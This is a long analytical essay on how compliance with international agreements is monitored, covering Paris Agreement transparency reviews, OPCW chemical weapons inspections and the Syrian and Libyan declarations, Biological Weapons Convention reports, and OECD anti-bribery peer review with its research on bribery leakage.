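In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements* (2022), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz ran survey experiments on national samples of Americans. Reading that foreign countries had criticised a government over its Paris Agreement commitments increased respondents' support for compliance. The effect was largest when the government had kept some of its commitments, and smaller when it had kept none or all of them. Governments that had partly complied could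 weaken the effect by defending themselves. Democrats responded more than Republicans.

These experiments show the effect criticism can have when people hear it. In the actual review, experts are not allowed to call a target inadequate, other governments ask polite questions, and few journalists attend. Support in a survey also does not mean that a new law will follow, especially in a country that has since left the agreement. The finding is more useful to campaigners, who can use the published reports to criticise a government in terms that the official reviewers must avoid.

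Scholars of climate transparency have long doubted that disclosure makes governments more ambitious. In a 2019 article, Gupta and van Asselt asked whether transparency furthers accountability or distracts from it, and pointed out that governments continue their disputes over who should do what when they design the reporting rules. In *Transparency Requirements under the Paris Agreement and their (Un)likely Impact on Strengthening the Ambition of Nationally Determined Contributions* (2020), Weikmans, van Asselt and Timmons Roberts were sceptical that the new reports would lead to stronger targets.

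The design of the regime supports their doubts. One country may promise an absolute cut and another a cut relative to its own forecast, so outsiders struggle to tell which is making the greater effort. If a country forecasts that its emissions will double and promises to stay 30 percent below that forecast, it can let them rise by 40 percent and still report that it met its target. The experts can confirm that the country is on course, but they are not allowed to say that the forecast was unrealistic.

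Governments may revise the reporting rules by 2028, according to PATPA's *Lessons learned from the first Biennial Transparency Reports*, a summary of experience from a network of climate reporting officials. They could require every country that sets its target against a forecast to publish its assumptions, and let reviewers compare those assumptions with independent projections. Reviewers would still not judge the target, but journalists could easily see whether a country could meet it without doing anything.

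## Chemical weapons declarations and inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, OPCW inspectors can enter a bunker and compare the number of shells inside with the number the government declared. They have watched governments destroy tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agents, but have had much less success finding weapons that governments did not declare.

### From declaration to destruction

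In its first declaration, a state has to list its chemical weapons by type, quantity and location, along with every plant that has made them since 1946, and submit a general plan for destroying them. Inspectors then visit the storage sites and check the stock against the list. They can also seal a bunker so that nobody can remove weapons from it unnoticed.

Before destruction begins, the state and the OPCW's staff agree on how inspectors will work at each site, and the Executive Council of 41 member governments approves the arrangements. The state chooses a method, such as incineration, and destroys the weapons itself. Inspectors watch, and a weapon counts as destroyed only when they have confirmed its destruction.

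The OPCW cannot declare a weapon on a government's behalf. Its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) describes the staff's role as giving advice and verifying what a state declares and destroys. If inspectors find an undeclared bomb, the government still has to declare it.

A state that declares chemical weapons normally pays for both their destruction and the inspectors, which makes an honest declaration more expensive. Foreign aid can offset this cost, as when Western governments helped Russia pay to destroy its stockpile.

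The United States and Russia accounted for more than nine-tenths of the chemical weapons declared worldwide, and both missed the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying them. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Other members tolerated the delay, which is easier when inspectors can see how much is left and how fast it is shrinking.

### Factories that could make weapons

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses, so the treaty also covers private industry. Governments collect figures from companies and send the OPCW a declaration each year. The strictest rules apply to agents such as sarin and mustard gas. A country may keep no more than one tonne of these agents in total, and only for purposes such as research and protection. The rules for other chemicals depend on how easily someone could turn them into weapons.

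| Chemicals | Example | Yearly amount at which a plant must usually be declared | Minimum notice of a routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in mustard gas | 1 tonne | 48 hours |
| Chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a weapon in the First World War | 30 tonnes | 120 hours |
| Most other organic chemicals | Many solvents | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |

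Before the Covid pandemic, inspectors made 241 industrial visits a year to a pool of nearly 5,000 plants. At that rate they would visit the average plant about once every 20 years, although they visit riskier plants more often. They check that the declaration is accurate and that the plant isn't making anything it shouldn't. Routine visits make it harder to divert a legitimate factory to making nerve gas, so a government that wanted to make it would have more reason to build a separate, secret plant.

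These checks do not cover some dangerous chemicals. Armies used chlorine as a weapon in 1915, and using it that way is illegal, but the treaty does not list it because it is so common in water treatment and manufacturing. The treaty also bans the use of riot control agents, such as tear gas, in warfare. Governments must declare which of these agents they hold for policing, but they do not have to accept regular inspections of them. The Director-General told members in 2025 that the OPCW therefore cannot verify that states use them only for policing. By then, laboratories had confirmed the presence of CS, a common tear gas, in samples that Ukraine collected near the front line.

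### Managed access

Companies worry that inspectors will learn their trade secrets, and armies have many other secrets to protect. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, but it became less enthusiastic as officials considered what foreign inspectors might see on American bases. Britain ran practice inspections at its own military sites and concluded that a base could admit inspectors without giving up its secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses these concerns through managed access, which lets a government limit what inspectors see as long as it makes every reasonable effort to address their suspicion in another way.

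Suppose inspectors suspect that a Ruritanian missile base stores nerve gas. The commander may put away documents, switch off computers and cover the missiles' guidance equipment with sheets. The inspectors' instruments may be set to show only whether a sample contains a banned chemical or its residue. If the base has 40 similar bunkers, the commander may open only 10, but the inspectors choose which.

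If four of the 40 bunkers contain gas, inspectors who choose 10 at random have a 70 percent chance of picking at least one of the four. If Ruritania has put all the gas in one bunker, the chance falls to 25 percent. Managed access therefore works best against a large stock, and a small hidden one may well go undetected. The inspectors can improve their odds by using intelligence to pick the bunkers, or by asking to see more of them if the commander's explanations are unconvincing.

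### The inspection nobody requests

Routine inspections cover only the sites that a government declares. To check for hidden sites, the treaty lets any member ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The accused government has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

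In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can arrive 12 hours after the accused state learns of the request, but the state may take up to 108 more hours to let them inside the site. That gives it as much as five days to remove evidence. Doing so would be risky, because inspectors may monitor vehicles leaving the site once the team reaches the perimeter, and a hurried clean-up can miss nerve agent residues.

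No government appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. A government that accuses another is embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and may face a request in return. It may also have to reveal how it learned about the site. The possibility of a challenge could still deter some cheating, but probably not much after almost 30 years without one.

The OPCW's staff can't make up for this reluctance, because they can't start such an inspection themselves. Asked about alleged chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, the Director-General said that the staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative" (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). The matter was left to member governments, and none had made a sufficiently substantiated request.

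### What 72,304 tonnes measures

In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that members had destroyed every chemical weapon stockpile they had declared, 72,304 tonnes of agent in all. Inspectors watched the destruction, so the figure is far more reliable than a government's own claim would be.

The OPCW's destruction percentage covers only the weapons that governments declare. If Ruritania has 120 tonnes of nerve gas, declares 100 and destroys them, the OPCW will correctly record that Ruritania has destroyed 100 percent of its declared stock, although 20 tonnes remain. If a later government declares those 20 tonnes, the figure will drop to 83 percent, and Ruritania's record will look worse because it reported more truthfully.

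The total also leaves out countries that never joined, such as North Korea, whose stock South Korea's defence ministry has estimated at thousands of tonnes. Destroying a declared stock also doesn't prove that a state has no other weapons. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a Soviet-designed nerve agent. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

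### Syria declares its weapons

In August 2013 the Syrian military attacked areas outside Damascus with sarin, killing more than 1,400 people, according to Kimball's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (2026). The United States threatened air strikes. Under American and Russian pressure, President Bashar al-Assad's government agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention to avert the strikes (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026), and it acceded on 14 September.

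Syria declared its programme that autumn, and by the middle of 2014 an international operation had shipped the declared chemicals out of the country during its civil war. Kimball puts the amount removed at 1,308 metric tons, just under 2 percent of the world total. Other countries destroyed the chemicals, and inspectors later verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

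OPCW members had given inspectors unusual powers in Syria. Inspectors could visit declared sites and, in most cases, any other site that a member government linked to the programme, without needing a challenge inspection. They soon found that Syria's declaration did not match what they saw. From 2014 the OPCW reported 26 outstanding issues, and Syria had resolved only seven of them by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 concerned potentially large quantities of agents and munitions.

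Meanwhile the attacks continued. OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that in October 2016 a military helicopter dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system in the town of Kafr Zeita, injuring 35 people. According to Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026), government forces used sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine in Douma in 2018, and the United States responded to both attacks with air strikes. Syria and Russia repeatedly denied that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*.

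The chlorine attacks did not require Syria to have hidden any of its 2013 stock, since anyone can buy chlorine. But if the declaration had been complete and the destruction thorough, Syria should have had no sarin in 2017 unless it had started making it again.

In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, declare the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of these. The following April, the full membership suspended Syria's voting rights and some other privileges, the first time it had done so to any member, according to Newsday. Losing a vote in The Hague mattered little to a government that was using the weapons to fight for its survival, and the suspension had no visible effect.

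Assad's government filed almost all of its required monthly reports while it was hiding sarin bombs. A 2013 decision required Syria to report every month on its destruction of chemical weapons, and by early 2026 it had filed 137 of these reports. No more than about 15 can date from after Assad's fall, so his officials must have filed at least 120.

### Syria opens its archives

Rebels overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024. The new government, led by Ahmed al-Sharaa, invited the OPCW's Director-General to Damascus in February 2025, and inspectors began visiting sites the next month. The government also let the team that identifies the perpetrators of attacks into the country for the first time. The OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a decision by the Executive Council, refers to "more than 11 years of obstruction" under the old government.

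Assad's government had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now had information that more than 100 others might have been involved. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations, interviewed former weapons scientists and copied tens of thousands of pages of documents. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents.

The new government's leaders were willing to cooperate, but the army did not always follow. Former weapons scientists had told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the OPCW asked the authorities to leave them in place. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that somebody had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors saw parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders, but they could no longer examine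 the cylinders intact.

The American and Israeli war with Iran also interrupted the work. The inspectors left Syria on 17 March 2026 because of the danger and returned later in the spring. In May they searched several sites in the coastal and central areas and found dozens of undeclared munitions. The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026) quotes Syria's ambassador to the OPCW as counting more than 70 rockets and bombs. The inspectors also found sarin ingredients and hexamine, a stabiliser Assad's forces had used to make sarin. Some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

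Syria then followed the ordinary procedure. In June it amended its declaration, and in July the Executive Council approved the arrangements for storage and destruction. In August, inspectors confirmed that the stocks they examined matched the new declaration and watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting. The bombs were empty and fell under the treaty's category three, which covers unfilled munitions and equipment for releasing chemical agents, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026).

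| | Declared under Assad | Known by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 26 | More than 100 others suspected |
| Production facilities | 27, all destroyed | One more declared |
| Chemical agents and ingredients | 1,308 metric tons removed, all destroyed | A further ingredient of nerve agents declared; total hidden amount unknown |
| Munitions found in May 2026 | None | More than 70, of which inspectors have verified the destruction of 42 |

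The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July. The broadcaster DW reported that 67 states co-sponsored the decision and that the Council adopted it by consensus. Under the 2021 decision, Syria was to recover its rights only after meeting all three demands from 2020, and in May 2026 it had not fully met any of them. But members had agreed in November 2025 to let the Council consider partial progress. This change was sensible because the original terms would have kept punishing a cooperative government for secrets it had inherited, which might have given that government less reason to look for more.

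At the annual conference in November 2026, the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said that a team had just identified what it believed was more equipment for making or using chemical weapons. She and Syrian ministers had agreed to speed up the work, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*. Syria's emergencies minister told the conference that destroying a first chemical missile was a historic turning point, as Shatta (2026) reported for the state news agency in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*. However, inspectors have yet to visit most of the suspected locations, and the ambassador to the OPCW has said he does not expect Syria ever to have a completely accurate declaration.

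### Two readings of the Syrian record

On a favourable reading, declaration and inspection removed most of a dangerous arsenal in under a year, during a war, from a government that had just gassed its own citizens. Kimball writes that the operation disposed of the "vast majority" of the stock. Nobody can calculate the exact share without knowing how much Assad kept, but 1,308 tons of agents and ingredients is a large amount, and it can no longer be used in an attack. No later chemical attack in Syria killed nearly as many people as the one in August 2013. The smaller stock may be one reason, though fear of further air strikes and the changing course of the war could also explain it.

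The critical reading is that Assad gave up only what he could spare, while treaty membership protected him from attack. Britain told the Security Council that the May find disproved the Assad government's repeated claim that it had no active programme after 2014, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*. France said the find was only beginning to reveal the extent of the hidden programme.

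Russia told the Security Council in September 2026 that Syria could have settled the questions about its declaration much earlier if the OPCW's staff had acted in good faith instead of politicising the issue for over a decade. This is hard to believe now that inspectors have found undeclared bombs, rockets and sarin ingredients. Russia made a better point in June when it objected to assigning blame quickly. A rocket in a bunker shows that somebody hid it, but investigators need other evidence to establish who fired a similar one at a particular town.

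The first two readings are each partly correct. The inspectors did well at the task the treaty is designed for, counting declared weapons and seeing them destroyed. They also noticed early on that the declaration was false, and the finds of 2026 have proved them right. But inconsistent figures did not show them where the missing bombs were, and a government that controls the roads, the witnesses and the archives can keep inspectors from finding out for years. The fall of the government removed that obstacle after sanctions and air strikes had failed to.

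Syria also offers an unusually direct comparison for the dispute over whether states break treaties because they are unwilling or unable to comply. Assad's government knew where the weapons were and concealed them. Al-Sharaa's government wants to find them but lacks money, specialists and control of some areas, so the United States and six other countries are helping. Another suspension would do little to help al-Sharaa's government find the weapons, just as advice and equipment would have done little to get the truth from Assad.

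Syria's new government has been less punctual with its monthly reports than the old one was. In late May 2026, while Syrian officials were helping inspectors catalogue the hidden munitions, the OPCW noted that it had not yet received the country's latest report.

### Libya's corrected declaration

Libya followed a similar course with much less publicity. Muammar Gaddafi renounced chemical weapons in December 2003, and Libya joined the treaty early the next year. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas, a much larger quantity of precursor chemicals and more than 3,000 empty bombs. Destruction was slow, but other governments generally treated Libya as a model of voluntary disarmament.

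After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, Libya's new authorities reported mustard gas and several hundred munitions, mostly artillery shells, that he had not declared. Inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012. Libya destroyed the remaining mustard gas by early 2014, and Germany destroyed the last of the ingredients a few years later.

The hidden Libyan stock was small compared with the declared one, so the first declaration was still useful. But inspectors had been visiting Libya for seven years without any public dispute like the one over Syria, so a lack of open questions about a country's declaration is weak evidence that it is complete. Most members have never had a change of government that gave outsiders a reason to search their bunkers again.

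A government may correct its declaration without having lied in the original. Albania joined the treaty in the 1990s and later found about 16 tonnes of chemical agents in a bunker left over from its communist period. It declared them, accepted foreign help and in 2007 became the first country to finish destroying its stock. Treating every late addition as an offence would discourage governments from looking for forgotten stocks.

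### Biological weapons reports without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans germ weapons. It gave members nine months to destroy any they had, but it has no inspectorate to check that they did. In 1986 members agreed to exchange yearly reports called confidence-building measures, which they expanded in 1991. Governments use these to describe their high-security laboratories, defensive research, vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks of disease and any past weapons programmes. The reports are due each April, but filing them is a political commitment that the treaty itself does not contain.

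For most of the period since then, fewer than half of the members have filed a report in any given year. Participation rose above half in the 2020s, which is still low, given that a country with no relevant laboratories can complete the form in an afternoon. Quality also varies widely. Some governments send hundreds of pages, while others tick a box for "nothing to declare" and give no details. Many reports are available only to other governments. A small United Nations office collects and circulates them, but it has no authority to check whether they are true.

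The Soviet Union showed how little such reports can reveal. It was one of the three governments that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention, yet it greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme around the time the treaty took effect. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak and prepared to produce anthrax and smallpox as weapons.

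The Soviet government submitted yearly reports from the first round in 1987, but it listed laboratories without admitting what some of them were for. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia acknowledged for the first time in its report an offensive programme that had continued until that year. The American government has complained ever since that the account was incomplete.

States have destroyed 72,304 tonnes of weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, and it did not expose the Soviet programme, the largest germ weapons programme in history. This contrast does not establish that inspectors made the difference, because the two treaties also differ in other ways. The Soviet programme was more than a decade old when the first reports under the biological treaty were due, so the reports can't have caused the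 violation, although they failed to end it.

Biological weapons are also harder to inspect. A chemical arsenal large enough to win battles weighs many tonnes and sits in bunkers, whereas a laboratory can grow a dangerous stock of bacteria from a single vial within weeks. Equipment used to make vaccines can often make biological weapons too. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the biological treaty, arguing that they would endanger commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. The draft included managed access, which had been enough to win American support for chemical inspections a few years earlier.

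There is also a selection effect. Governments accepted strict inspection of weapons that many generals had come to regard as a nuisance, and that the two largest possessors already planned to destroy. These governments might have complied fairly well with a weaker treaty. Syria, which valued its weapons highly, cheated despite the inspectors.

The OPCW had staff whose job was to find discrepancies in Syria's chemical weapons declaration, but nobody had that job for the Soviet Union's biological reports. This difference does not depend on how keen governments were to disarm. The OPCW staff compared Syria's declaration with evidence from the ground and told other governments, year after year, which parts did not match. When Assad fell, they already had a list of 19 unanswered questions to put to his former scientists.

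## Peer review at the OECD

The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention targets bribes that companies pay, usually abroad and often to win contracts their own governments want them to have. The convention's 46 members have promised to prosecute such companies anyway, and officials from other members review whether they do. This regime has produced some of the best evidence that peer review can change behaviour, because researchers have measured bribery as well as laws. They have also found signs that the regime may have led companies from countries outside the convention to bribe more.

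### Governments that answer for their companies

A government that reports under the torture convention answers for its own police, whom it can order to stop torturing people. Under the Anti-Bribery Convention, it answers for thousands of private firms working abroad. Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, call this a two-tiered compliance problem. Substantive compliance here means investigating and punishing companies, while effectiveness means fewer bribes. A state can do its best and still have companies that bribe, or do nothing while its companies behave well, perhaps because they fear American prosecutors, who often pursue foreign firms.

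Prosecuting foreign bribery can hurt the prosecuting country's economy. Suppose a Ruritanian builder bribes a minister in Sylvania to win a port contract. The victims live in Sylvania, and Ruritania could lose jobs if the builder is convicted. If Ruritania prosecutes and other countries do not, a builder from one of them will pay the bribe and get the contract. American companies complained of this after 1977, when the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act made it a crime for them to bribe foreign officials. In 1988 Congress told the president to negotiate similar rules with other OECD members. Many European governments still tolerated foreign bribery, and some gave tax breaks for it.

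A government in this position wants to know whether its rivals are prosecuting too. Jongen surveyed participants in the reviews, and 84 percent agreed that without them it would be difficult to find out what other countries were doing about foreign bribery.

### From questionnaire to published report

The Working Group on Bribery, which consists of officials from all the member states, reviews each country in successive phases. Phase 1 checks whether the country's laws match the convention. It relies entirely on the government's own answers to a questionnaire, according to *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention’s Necessary Dual Commitments* (Denler, 2022). Anyone can look up a statute, which limits the risk of relying on those answers. Phase 2 examines how the country applies those laws. Phases 3 and 4, which began in 2010 and 2016, concentrate on whether it brings cases.

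A Phase 4 review starts with a standard questionnaire and extra questions about the country. Two other members act as lead examiners, and their experts spend two to four days in the country with OECD staff, according to the OECD's (2023) guide to the procedure. They talk to prosecutors, judges, police, tax officials, companies and campaign groups. Other members can comment on how well the country cooperates with foreign investigations. The reviewed government doesn't control this evidence, because foreign prosecutors know whether it answered their requests for bank records.

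The examiners and staff then draft a report, which the whole group discusses in up to three readings. Members adopt it by "consensus minus one", so the reviewed country can have its objections recorded but cannot block the report. The OECD publishes the report with a press release, which governments take seriously. One delegate told Jongen that the group sometimes spends longer negotiating the wording of the press release than the wording of the report.

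Within two years the country must explain in writing what it has done about the recommendations. If it has done too little, the group may repeat the whole evaluation, write to ministers, send a high-level mission, require an action plan or issue a public statement. The group cannot fine anyone. Drago Kos, who then chaired the group, said in 2015 that "we cannot literally force them to do anything".

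The examiners have limited access to information. A country need not disclose anything its own laws protect, and the OECD (2024) publishes submissions from companies and campaigners only if the reviewed country agrees. But the reports can still be blunt. The Phase 3 report on Australia criticised the country because only one of 28 allegations referred to the federal police had led to prosecutions.

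### Counting bribes that nobody admits

Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, tested whether the tougher Phase 3 reviews changed how foreign companies behaved in Vietnam. They could not rely on a direct question about bribes, because the share of firms from member states that refused to answer one rose from about 26 to 33 percent when Phase 3 began. If the refusals came mostly from firms that bribed, recorded bribery would have fallen even without a fall in actual bribery.

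Researchers used a list experiment, which lets firms admit to bribery without anyone knowing which firms have done so. Suppose 1,000 firms receive a list of three harmless activities, such as hiring a local law firm, and each says only how many of them it has done. They report 1,600 activities in total. Another 1,000 firms, chosen at random, receive the same list with "paid a bribe" added, and they report 1,850. The two groups should have done about the same number of harmless activities, so the extra 250 are bribes, and about 25 percent of the firms paid one. A firm that answers "two" doesn't reveal whether it paid a bribe. A firm that answers "four" does, so researchers choose harmless activities that few firms combine.

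The real averages were 1.629 and 1.882, which means about 25.3 percent of foreign firms paid a bribe while registering in Vietnam. The method protects firms but makes the estimate less precise. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, and it is larger for comparisons between groups.

Jensen and Malesky used the 2010 to 2016 editions of a yearly business survey. They analysed the 5,689 foreign firms that had registered after 2005, since managers might not remember earlier registrations well. Their difference-in-differences study compared firms that registered before and after the start of 2010, and firms from member states with firms from elsewhere. The members' firms were mostly Japanese and South Korean, and the others mostly came from Taiwan, China and Singapore. Most firms register only once, so the study compares earlier arrivals with later ones rather than following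 the same firms over time.

### A fall and a rise

Before 2010, about 30 percent of firms from member states paid bribes to register, compared with 21 percent of firms from other countries. Among firms that registered later, the share had fallen by 8 points for member states and risen to nearly 27 percent for other countries. The table shows the estimated changes after adjusting for industry, size and some other differences between firms.

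| Where the firm is from | Change in share of firms that bribed (points) | Change relative to non-members' firms (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Countries outside the convention | +14.4 | – |
| All member states | −4.9 | −19.3 |
| Members that had recently investigated or punished a company | −8.1 | −22.5 |
| Members that had not | +0.5 | −13.9 |

The drop of nearly twenty percentage points (19.3) that Jensen and Malesky describe is the change in bribery by members' firms relative to other firms. In this version of the model, members' firms reduced their own bribery by only about 5 points, so most of the gap opened because other firms bribed more. The relative estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 5 to 34 points.

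The results for government contracts were inconclusive. A second list experiment found that 19.3 percent of firms competing for such contracts had paid kickbacks, and that members' firms were about 14 percentage points less likely to have done so. But the question covered only the previous year, so Jensen and Malesky could not compare behaviour before and after 2010. The difference may only show that companies from some countries were always more honest. It also lost statistical significance in some versions of the model.

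The estimate of 19.3 for registration bribes is right only if bribery by members' firms would also have risen by 14.4 points without the reviews, an assumption known as parallel trends. Jensen and Malesky report that their findings held up when they tested this assumption. They also point out that many observers thought corruption was growing in Vietnam after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2007, a trend that would have affected all foreign firms.

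Another possible reason for the rise is that companies from outside the convention bribed more because their rivals had stopped, in which case the reviews themselves changed the comparison group. A check on trends before 2010 cannot detect this response, because it would have begun only after the reviews did. If it accounts for half of the 14.4-point rise, the reviews reduced bribery by members' firms by about 12 points. If it accounts for all of the rise, the reduction was about 5 points, which is probably too small to distinguish from zero in a survey of this size.

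### Reviewers or prosecutors

Phase 3 brought closer scrutiny, but it also coincided with more prosecution. Members opened 80 new investigations in the four years before it and 150 in the four years after. Jensen and Malesky tried to separate the effects of scrutiny and prosecution by comparing firms from states that enforced the law with firms from states that did not. Bribery fell among firms from the enforcing states and stayed flat among the others. They concluded that the risk of embarrassment in a published report can stop bribery from growing, but that only the threat of punishment reduces it.

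The data barely support this distinction, plausible as it is. Relative to firms from outside the convention, the estimates for the two groups are 22.5 and 13.9 points, a difference of less than 9, and each has a margin of error of at least 17. Another comparison suggests that reviews may matter even without prosecutions. When Jensen and Malesky looked only at Vietnam's main Asian investors, bribery by Japanese and South Korean firms fell by 21 points relative to Taiwanese and Singaporean ones, although neither Japan nor South Korea was doing much to punish foreign bribery at the time. The comparison is useful because the four economies are similar, and because Taiwan's disputed status makes joining international organisations hard, whatever its government thinks of bribery.

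Reviews and prosecutions are also hard to separate because one can lead to the other. According to Jongen, the working group threatened to blacklist British companies because of Britain's poor compliance, and Britain responded by rewriting its law in the Bribery Act of 2010. A bribery scandal had also put the government under pressure. In Jensen and Malesky's surveys, the share of British firms that bribed fell from 45 percent to 24 percent, though the figures are rough and come from a small sample. If both accounts are right, peer review helped produce a law that changed what companies did by making them fear prosecution.

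### Bribes that move elsewhere

The rise in bribery among outsiders surprised Jensen and Malesky, who joined two other researchers to explain it. In *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes*, Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) modelled how a rule can reduce bad behaviour among those it covers while increasing it among those it does not. They called this leakage, the term climate researchers use for emissions that move abroad when one country restricts them.

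The mechanism depends on competition. Suppose five firms want a licence in Sylvania that is worth $10 million, and each has an equal chance of getting it if all of them bribe. A $2.5 million bribe then buys a one-in-five chance, worth $2 million, so it loses money on average. If the convention leads two firms to drop out, each remaining firm has a one-in-three chance, worth $3.3 million, and the same bribe becomes profitable, so the official may collect at least as much in bribes as before.

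Chapman and colleagues also found that firms covered by the convention turned to bribery through intermediaries, which the convention bans along with direct bribery. This complicates Jensen and Malesky's result, because they set out to count only direct bribes. One of the "harmless" activities on their list was hiring a local consultant or law firm to obtain the licence, though they knew that such firms sometimes pay the bribe and hide it in their bill. If some companies responded to Phase 3 by hiring a consultant to bribe for them, direct bribery would have fallen by more than bribery as a whole.

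Part of the improvement in Vietnam may also have come from companies staying away instead of behaving better. Crippa (2023), in *Do Corporate Regulations Deter or Stimulate Investment?*, studied where 3,871 firms invested between 2006 and 2011. Firms from member states were up to 27 percent more likely than others to invest in moderately corrupt countries such as Mexico and Italy, but 52 percent less likely to invest in extremely corrupt ones, including Vietnam. Crippa argues that a manager in a moderately corrupt country can refuse a bribe by pointing to the law at home and still win business on merit. Where corruption is extreme, refusing means losing the business, so firms covered by the convention leave the market to others.

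### A worldwide test

Vietnam is only one country, so Crippa, Malesky and Picci looked for the same pattern worldwide. They collected 1,445 cases of alleged cross-border bribery between 2000 and 2019. Counting all of them would make countries with the most diligent prosecutors look the most corrupt, so they dropped every case that first came to light in the company's home country. That left 658 cases, which authorities elsewhere had found first.

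Before a country entered Phase 3, its companies' record followed a similar trend to that of companies elsewhere, which supports the assumption of parallel trends. Afterwards a gap opened, and it was consistently significant from the fourth year. By the sixth year, members had about one fewer case a year than the comparison predicted. Crippa and colleagues describe this as a fall of 135 percent, relative to members' earlier average of 0.74 cases a year. The figure can exceed 100 percent because it measures the gap between two groups, which can grow by that much if one of them is getting worse. Phase 2 had no such effect, so the timing fits the start of tougher reviews.

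To separate compliance from leakage, Crippa and colleagues compared foreign markets by how much members' companies competed there with companies that Phase 3 did not cover. They reasoned that leakage requires such competition, so any change in markets with almost none of it must come entirely from compliance. They then assumed that compliance was the same in every market and attributed the rest of the gap to leakage. The percentages in the table are relative to the average number of cases for a pair of countries that Phase 3 did not affect.

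| Competition with firms that Phase 3 did not cover | Total change in the gap | Attributed to compliance | Attributed to leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −100% | −100% | None |
| Middle | −143% | −100% | +43% |
| High | −286% | −100% | +186% |

On these figures, tougher reviews increased the total number of bribes in the most competitive markets, because outsiders added almost two for each one that members' companies stopped paying. This result depends heavily on the assumption of constant compliance. Members' companies probably paid more bribes to begin with in the more competitive markets. If they cut their bribery by the same proportion everywhere, the number of cases would fall most in those markets even without leakage.

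The way the study counts cases could also exaggerate compliance. If British prosecutors become more active after Phase 3 and open a case that American prosecutors would otherwise have opened a year later, the case counts as one discovered at home and disappears from the data, even though the company paid the bribe. Members enforced 674 cases in the five years after entering Phase 3, up from 355, so this could have happened fairly often. Crippa and colleagues think more activity at home is unlikely to affect which cases other countries find first.

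The two studies measure bribery in very different ways, and both find that members' companies improved relative to others after 2010, so something about the convention's third phase probably worked. They provide much weaker evidence of how many bribes it prevented overall. Drafters can still learn from the leakage research that a rule for companies should cover the main competitors from the start, or it may shift business to the least scrupulous firms.

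### What the reviewers themselves think

Jongen's 2015 survey drew responses from 74 of the 192 national delegates and OECD staff invited to take part. Jongen also carried out 17 interviews between 2014 and 2020. About 76 percent of survey respondents said peer review put strong peer pressure on governments, and 72 percent said it gave a largely or completely accurate picture of a country's performance. Ninety percent of the delegates who responded felt under pressure to act on the recommendations they had received.

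Interviews suggest that much of this pressure is social. Delegates meet four times a year and get to know each other well. At each meeting they report on investigations, and colleagues can ask why nothing has happened about an allegation. One delegate feared looking like "some sort of banana republic" in front of economic partners. Delegates also dread the extra work of a repeat evaluation, which one called "the very worst of the bad things that could happen to us".

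Pressure from peer review often fails to reach the people who could act on it. A justice ministry official who has to return to Paris in three months may badly want progress, but officials in the finance ministry have never attended a meeting. Only about half of the respondents thought the group put strong pressure on governments through public opinion. One delegate said that a negative report "hardly caused a stir" when they told their government about it. Foreign bribery has few visible victims at home, so voters rarely ask about it.

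A scandal can quickly lead a country to enforce its bribery laws. Germany began prosecuting far more actively after a scandal involving the engineering company Siemens. One delegate said, only half joking, that a large bribery scandal was the best thing to hope for. Peer review helps after a scandal because reformers can use a report that already lists the gaps in the law.

Participants broadly agreed that political will decides whether a country complies. None of the delegates Jongen interviewed found the obligations unclear, which counts against one of the managerial school's main explanations. Many countries lacked investigators and money, but these are mostly rich countries, and their governments had usually chosen to spend the money on fighting other crimes. Jongen concludes that the enforcement school best explains the failures, while training and contacts help countries that already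 want to prosecute.

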